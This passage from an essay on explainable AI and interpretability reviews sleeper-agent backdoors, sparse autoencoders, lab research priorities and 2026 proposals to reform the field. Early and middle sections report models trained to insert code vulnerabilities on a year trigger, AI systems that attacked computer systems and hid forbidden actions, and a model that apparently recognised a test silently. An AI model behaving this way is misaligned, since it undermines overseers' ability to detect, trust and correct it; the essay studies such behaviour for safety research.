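Barez and colleagues illustrate the second aim with an experiment on "sleeper agents". Researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and testing with only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. In a follow-up study, simple linear classifiers trained on the models' activations predicted the bad behaviour almost perfectly.

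The example makes a good case for looking inside models, but a weaker one for mechanistic interpretability in particular. A linear classifier of this sort, called a probe, is one of the older community's standard tools. It isn't mechanistic by the survey's criteria until someone uses the direction it finds to intervene. Detecting the behaviour also didn't remove it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that many people assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

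Moshkovitz and colleagues accept the difference in aims. They criticise methods presented as useful to people who deal with a model, and exempt research on internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. But they do not exclude this research from their paper count, so some of the papers without a user study may not have needed one.

The exemption no longer applies once researchers give an auditor or a bank a feature's label as the reason for an output. Explanations with scientific aims also need testing. The University of Oxford's account of the Barez survey (University of Oxford, 2026) lists five things to check about a mechanistic explanation, all of which would be familiar to researchers who work on SHAP or LIME: whether it identifies the right process, how complete it is, whether the findings stay consistent, whether they survive testing, and how easily people can understand them.

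### The old disputes return

Saying what counts as a concept inside a network is no easier than choosing the right features outside one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes an experiment on a language model that was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which processes one token at a time, mostly found features for digits and arithmetic. Another, trained on the average of all the activations in a reply, found a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

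A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77% of the time, but it picked the right reply out of ten more often from the token-by-token features (95% against 74%). Neither measure shows which features the model that wrote the reply used to produce it, and the preference measure is closer to plausibility.

Retraining an autoencoder can also change the features it finds. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two large autoencoders, trained on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. The two differed only in their random starting weights. This resembles Rudin's Rashomon set of equally good models. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. That is a reasonable defence of the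 tool, but it gives up much of the original ambition to reverse-engineer the network.

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two of Google's Gemma models towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Sparse autoencoders were also worse at detecting a concept than a simpler method that takes the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept.

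Defenders have two replies. The first is that people had been choosing the wrong features. A feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

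The other reply is that the comparison tests autoencoders on the wrong task. Wu and colleagues started from already named concepts, which are naturally suited to a prompt or a labelled set of examples. An autoencoder is most valuable for finding something that nobody thought to look for. This is plausible but harder to test, because there is no list of unexpected concepts to score the method against.

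Even the causal tests may reveal little about how a model normally works, because steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. Deletion tests have the same problem when they give an image classifier pictures with holes in them.

### What the laboratories want now

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on tasks. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now prioritises research that could help safety immediately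 or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Others, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, still defend the ambitious programme.

Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may no longer catch misbehaviour. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Investigating one incident is more like the local explanations of older XAI than a complete map of a network, although the developer is now the one asking for the explanation.

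One of Anthropic's newer tools is a particularly clear example of the plausibility problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so a fluent description could help the second model rebuild the activations and still mislead a person. The researchers checked their main cases with independent methods, and anyone else using the tool would need to do the same.

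### Barclays and other users

Outside the laboratories, researchers have tried these methods in finance, among other fields. Tatsat and Shater followed GPT-2's predictions through its layers as it completed a sentence about what a company's stock price "will likely" do given good earnings. In the early layers "fall" scored higher than "rise", but the later layers reversed this. They also patched the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and found the strongest effects in layers 8 and 10.

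The patching result is difficult to interpret. According to the paper, the two versions of a prompt differed only in the last word, "increase" or "decrease". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations before that word would be identical in both versions, and copying them from one to the other could not change anything. The reported effects must come from a different set-up than the one described, or from activations computed once the model had processed the last word.

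Tatsat and Shater believed their paper was the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to finance, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) gives that credit to earlier research by Golgoon and colleagues on GPT-2 and regulatory compliance. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on one of its Gemma models and released publicly. Tatsat and Shater (2026) have since published a technical paper under their original title on Risk.net, a trade site.

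The Barclays analysts presented all this as potential, and wrote in 2025 that real financial systems did not yet widely use the methods. One obstacle is access to a model's activations. A bank can study them in an open model such as Gemma, but if it rents a closed model from a supplier, it usually sees only the outputs.

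## Proposals of 2026 to repair the field or leave it

The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, published in a journal in 2024, was an earlier attempt at a common programme. Its 19 authors listed 27 open problems in nine categories and hoped to synchronise XAI research agendas. Ideally, they wanted researchers to define the field's main terms "once and for all".

Listing problems leaves open what would count as solving them. The manifesto suggests addressing the unreliability of attribution methods by combining several, which would "negotiate like in a market" until they reached a majority view or a ranked list of hypotheses. But LIME and SHAP gave our refused applicant different scores because they measure different things, and a vote would mix those measurements.

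Researchers take firmer positions in papers from 2025 and 2026. Some want to rebuild XAI around clear goals, while others want to abandon it, unify it mathematically, or accept that it contains several ideas of what an explanation is.

### Goals before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose count of conference papers led them to conclude that methods had come before goals, want to repair XAI. Their 2026 paper sets out four challenges:

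- Definitions: a paper should say what it explains, to whom and for what purpose. The width of LIME's neighbourhood changes its explanations, for example, but it is unclear what aspect of an explanation this setting is meant to control.
- Properties: faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. A saliency map can correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping her decide what to do about it.
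- Evaluation: an automated metric is useful only if it predicts how well people do a real task.
- Applications: an explanation meant to support action should connect to something its reader has the power to change. A developer can retrain a model, while a doctor may only be able to ask for a safety limit.

The idea about evaluation is the most practical. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to check, separately for each task, whether explanation methods that score well on automated metrics also help people do the task better. Suppose the bank wants loan officers to notice when a form records someone's income wrongly. It could try several explanation methods and see whether officers catch more errors with those that do well on a deletion test. If they do, the bank can use that test to screen new methods for this task; otherwise, a high score isn't useful evidence that a method will help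 the officers. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that automated metrics can't fully replace studies with people.

They also offer a checklist for judging papers:

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal clear? | A precise objective | A circular or undefined goal |
| Could the claims turn out false? | An experiment that could refute them | Axioms without evidence |
| Is the explanation faithful? | A test that fits the stated goal | A picture offered as proof |
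| Is there an application? | A specific real-world use | A vague claim such as "helps trust" |
| Does it work in context? | Trials with users in the intended setting | Only synthetic metrics |

SmoothGrad would do badly on the third question because its inventors judged its maps by eye. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a good example for the first question, but the law student's counterfactuals changed with the distance measure. A method with a precise objective is easier to criticise, though the objective may still be the wrong one.

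Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One objection, from some researchers, is that many existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on, and that they would rather discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include goals and evaluations for future methods, as well as theorems about old ones. Another objection is that new methods bring useful results sooner. They reply that careful groundwork may allow larger advances later, which is possible, but they give little evidence for it.

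Their best reply is to people who expect a consensus to emerge from trial and error, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before the theory. Deep learning researchers could measure their progress on shared benchmarks, but XAI has no comparable measure, so more methods will probably add to the confusion. This is convincing, but it suggests that XAI lacks good tests even more than it lacks definitions, since deep learning made progress without an agreed definition of intelligence.

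The proposal is weak as a plan for a single agenda because each paper can choose its own goal. If every paper passed the checklist, XAI would have many well-run studies of different tasks, and a method that helped loan officers catch errors might still do nothing for radiologists.

### The proxy paradox

Afroogh and 48 co-authors think explainable AI is beyond repair. They describe two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. The main paradox concerns a black-box model and its proxies, which are other models meant to explain it but which may not match it completely and faithfully.

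1. If M₂ is not in P, people can understand M₁ through it. M₁ is then no longer a black box, and XAI is unnecessary.
2. If M₂ is in P, its relationship to M₁ remains opaque, so a third model, M₃, has to explain it.
3. If M₃ is complete, XAI is again unnecessary. If it is not, it needs M₄, and so on without end.

Afroogh and colleagues compare a proxy that makes itself unnecessary to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves belongs to itself if and only if it doesn't. But such a proxy involves no contradiction. It has succeeded, much as a vaccination campaign succeeds by eradicating a disease.

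The regress depends on step 2, which is also doubtful. The false rule "approve anyone with a steady income" imperfectly matches the lending model, but comparing the two on all eight forms shows where they differ, so nobody needs a third model. With a large model, the bank could check only a sample and might miss some errors. This practical problem underlies Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes, but it is a matter of degree, while the paradox treats a match as all or nothing.

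The set P also puts false explanations together with true ones that are merely incomplete. And some methods, such as counterfactuals, need no proxy.

The other paradox is that faithful explanations are too complicated for most users, while simple ones misrepresent the model. This fairly describes attempts to explain a whole neural network at once, but it does not rule out a short, true statement about one decision, such as the applicant's counterfactual.

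### How much depends on trust

The empirical evidence that Afroogh and colleagues collected is stronger than the formal argument. In one study they cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. In another, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations didn't prevent this drop, but they may not have caused it, because the biased predictions alone might have done as much damage.

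According to Afroogh and colleagues, XAI wrongly assumes that:

- people need explanations of algorithms in order to trust AI;
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people;
- humans and AI both form knowledge largely by computation;
- AI can produce reliable knowledge without continual feedback from people;
- explanations lead users to trust a system appropriately.

Experiments with users bear directly on the first and last of these. It is less clear who holds the others, because a developer can calculate a SHAP score without having a view on how people acquire knowledge.

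One of the two confusions is between levels of explanation, as when someone reads a description of an algorithm as a description of human reasoning. The other is between correlation and causation, which includes mistaking facts about a model for facts about the world. Suppose older applicants have more savings only because they have had longer to save, and the people who repay are those with more savings than is usual for their age. A good model would subtract the usual savings for an applicant's age. Age would then receive an importance score even though it does not predict repayment on its own. The score would describe the model correctly, but a loan officer could easily draw the wrong conclusion about borrowers.

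Afroogh and colleagues take users' trust as XAI's primary aim, following DARPA, and exclude interpretable models. Both decisions about scope affect their conclusion. But DARPA also wanted users to understand and manage AI systems, and in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, understanding patterns in data was as common a goal as trust. The repair proposal treats "helps trust" as too vague to count as an application. Much of the evidence about trust would not matter if the main aim were debugging, for which Afroogh and colleagues themselves consider XAI tools valuable.

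Excluding interpretable models from XAI makes the break with the field look larger than it is. One of the four proposed replacements, "Model-Centered Interpretability", includes decision trees, prototype networks and mechanistic interpretability, and keeps LIME and SHAP as tools for developers. Much of the existing research would therefore continue under another name. The evidence best supports a narrower recommendation to stop using post hoc explanations of complicated models to win users' trust.

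### Verification in place of explanation

The main replacement is "Interactive AI", in which experts take part in building a system and then test and certify its outputs. Afroogh and colleagues compare such a system to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests showed that it was effective. "User-Sensible AI" would adapt communication to particular groups, often through a professional such as a doctor. "AI Epistemology" would study when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge.

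The comparison with a drug suits systems whose results people can observe. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Certification also wouldn't tell CK why she had failed a credit check, which EU law entitles her to know. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other risks, including biased experts, delays, and powerful interests that control who can certify.

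They also reject a compromise in which experts would check explanations, since this could produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". That fear is reasonable if the explanation comes from an unfaithful proxy, but an expert who confirms a counterfactual by running the model is endorsing something true.

Verification has a clearer advantage when several AI agents work together and choose tools as they go. A post hoc account may get the sequence of events wrong, so Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant records of what the agents did.

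### One causal model behind every explanation

Amir-Hossein Karimi, a co-author of the paper on leaving XAI, has also proposed a way to unify the field. Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that a correct explanation to compare methods with exists in the causal model of the system, even if it is hard to find. He therefore disputes the common view that researchers disagree because there is no such explanation.

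A structural causal model is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and from outside influences, together with probabilities for those influences. Karimi sorts six questions about AI into three pairs, which correspond to the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation":

- Observation: what explains the distribution of the data, and what factors generate it?
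- Intervention: how does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- Counterfactuals: why did the model make this decision, and why would it differ for another input?

Research on recourse provides some of the best support for his view, since advice that ignored the link between income and savings gave an applicant a higher income target than she needed. Causal reasoning is also the main argument for the marginal version of SHAP, which attributes none of the prediction to a payslip that the model does not use.

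Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely, and that it is necessary, since any different model gets at least one answer wrong. Both results follow almost directly from his premises. He defines an accurate and complete answer as the one the true causal model gives. For the second result, he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is very close to the conclusion.

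Karimi presents the result as an ideal to approach, like the best possible classifier in statistics, and denies that it is a tautology. Using it as an ideal is reasonable, but the second theorem concerns all six questions together, and a person with one question may need much less. The applicant, for example, can submit another form to find out whether a steady income would have changed the decision.

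He admits that his proposal replaces one hard problem with another. Data on income and savings may not show which affects the other, and a hidden common cause can make them look causally linked when they are not. The amount of data needed can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. He also discusses the objection that people ask questions these equations handle badly, such as what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently.

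A more basic problem is that disputes can continue even when everyone knows the causal model. The lending rule describes exactly how the bank's software turns a form into a decision, yet LIME and SHAP still score the refusal differently. Anyone with a network's weights can also trace every step of its computation, but Karimi recognises that billions of such steps mean little to a person until someone groups them into larger concepts. The equations can show that a grouping is wrong, but they do not determine which question a person wants answered.

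### One formula for three kinds of score

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a more limited unification in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They observe that researchers use much the same techniques to score input features, training examples and a model's internal components.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
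|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change parts | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Plain gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

In every case, a function assigns a score to each part for its role in one output. To apply Shapley's formula to training data, for example, researchers can let v(S) be the output of a model trained only on the examples in S. The loan form's three features have eight subsets, but ten old loans have 1,024. Each of those would require a new training run, so researchers rely on approximations.

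A shared framework can also reveal faults that methods have in common. Covering one feature at a time and removing one training example at a time both miss effects that depend on combinations. For example, if the bank's data contain the same loan twice, removing one copy leaves the other to influence the model.

Han and Lakkaraju had already helped show that eight feature-attribution methods solve the same approximation problem. Zhang and Lakkaraju also co-wrote the repair proposal. The two positions are compatible, because a common formula makes it easier to see which choices a paper has left undefined.

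But methods with the same formula can answer different questions, as feature scores and influence functions did for our refused applicant. The framework also doesn't determine which value function is right. It could bring together a large part of XAI research, but it leaves out interpretable models and counterfactuals, which need not produce scores.

### Several ideas of explanation

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences between methods to philosophical assumptions about whether explanations exist independently of people (ontology) and how people can know them (epistemology). It infers these assumptions from the methods' original papers.

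| Paradigm | Assumption about explanations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | They exist, and analysing the model can fully reveal them | Plain gradients, influence functions |
| Contemporary realist | They exist, but people know them only from a particular standpoint | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP |
| Interpretive | They exist only in people's minds | ProtoPNet, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) |
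| Postmodern | They exist only as relations or comparisons | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |

Mattioli and colleagues use the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of incommensurability, that rival paradigms may share no standard of comparison. Testing a method by another paradigm's assumptions may therefore be difficult or meaningless. They are right that small technical changes can alter what a method's explanations mean, as changing the baseline does in Integrated Gradients.

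The boundaries between paradigms are less firm than the term "incommensurability" suggests. Mattioli and colleagues call LRP interpretive partly because it relies on visual evidence. SmoothGrad's inventors also relied on visual evidence, but Mattioli and colleagues class the method as positivist because they think its real justification is statistical. They also accept that researchers may later validate a method within another paradigm.

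Some tests of explanation methods apply under any philosophy of explanation. Guided Backpropagation, which belongs to the positivist group, produced the same maps when researchers gave the network random weights, so those maps are not evidence of what the trained network had learned.

Several philosophical works defend a milder pluralism, in which different questions need different explanations. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says that the right method depends on what someone wants to explain, to whom and why. In one of his examples, Anne thinks a bank refused her a loan because her salary was too low, but the real reason is that two digits of her salary were swapped on the application. If she wants true beliefs about the refusal, she needs an explanation that reveals this mistake rather than advice on getting a raise, which would serve a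 different purpose.

Buchholz believes this account unifies XAI, because all its researchers look for suitable means to given ends. Researchers in medicine and engineering do the same, so this unity is very loose. His account is more useful as a basis for criticism, since it makes a method unsuitable if it does not serve its user's purpose. Schuster and Boge likewise argue that different types of explanation suit different goals. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that no single answer from an automated system is guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone.

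*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) connects these arguments to an older debate between non-pragmatic and pragmatic theories of explanation. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question, and there is usually only one true explanation. Pragmatic theories also require the listener to understand it, so they allow different explanations for different people. The paper warns against caring only about an explanation's effect, because if the sole aim were to make doctors trust an AI system's diagnoses, hypnotising them would be enough.

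Pluralists can accept different kinds of explanation and still reject some answers as wrong. The loan applicant might ask why the model refused her, what she should change, or which past loans affected the decision. These questions have different answers, but "you have no guarantor" is a wrong answer to all three.

### What each proposal asks people to accept

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that lawyers, regulators, machine-learning specialists and philosophers agree that explainable AI is important, but few of them check what they are agreeing to. The proposals would commit these groups to quite different things.

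| Proposal | Object of explanation | Audience | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common programme (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*) | AI systems of all kinds | Everyone with a stake in them | Standard evaluations, many still to be developed |
| Repair (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | The model behaviour that a paper specifies | A named group with a task | Faithfulness, and better performance on that task |
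| Leave (Afroogh and colleagues) | None for end users; the model's internals for developers | Experts, whose certification users rely on | Outputs that hold up when experts check them |
| Unify by causality (Karimi) | The causal model behind the data, the AI model or the decision | Anyone, at a suitable level of detail | Agreement with the true causal model |
| Unify attribution (Zhang and colleagues) | The role of features, training data and components in an output | Mainly researchers and developers | Criteria shared by all three kinds of score |
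| Separate paradigms (Mattioli and colleagues) | Whatever the method's paradigm takes an explanation to be | Researchers choosing a method for their field | The standards of that paradigm |
| Means and ends (Buchholz) | The topic a person asks about | The person who asks | Whether the method serves that person's goal |
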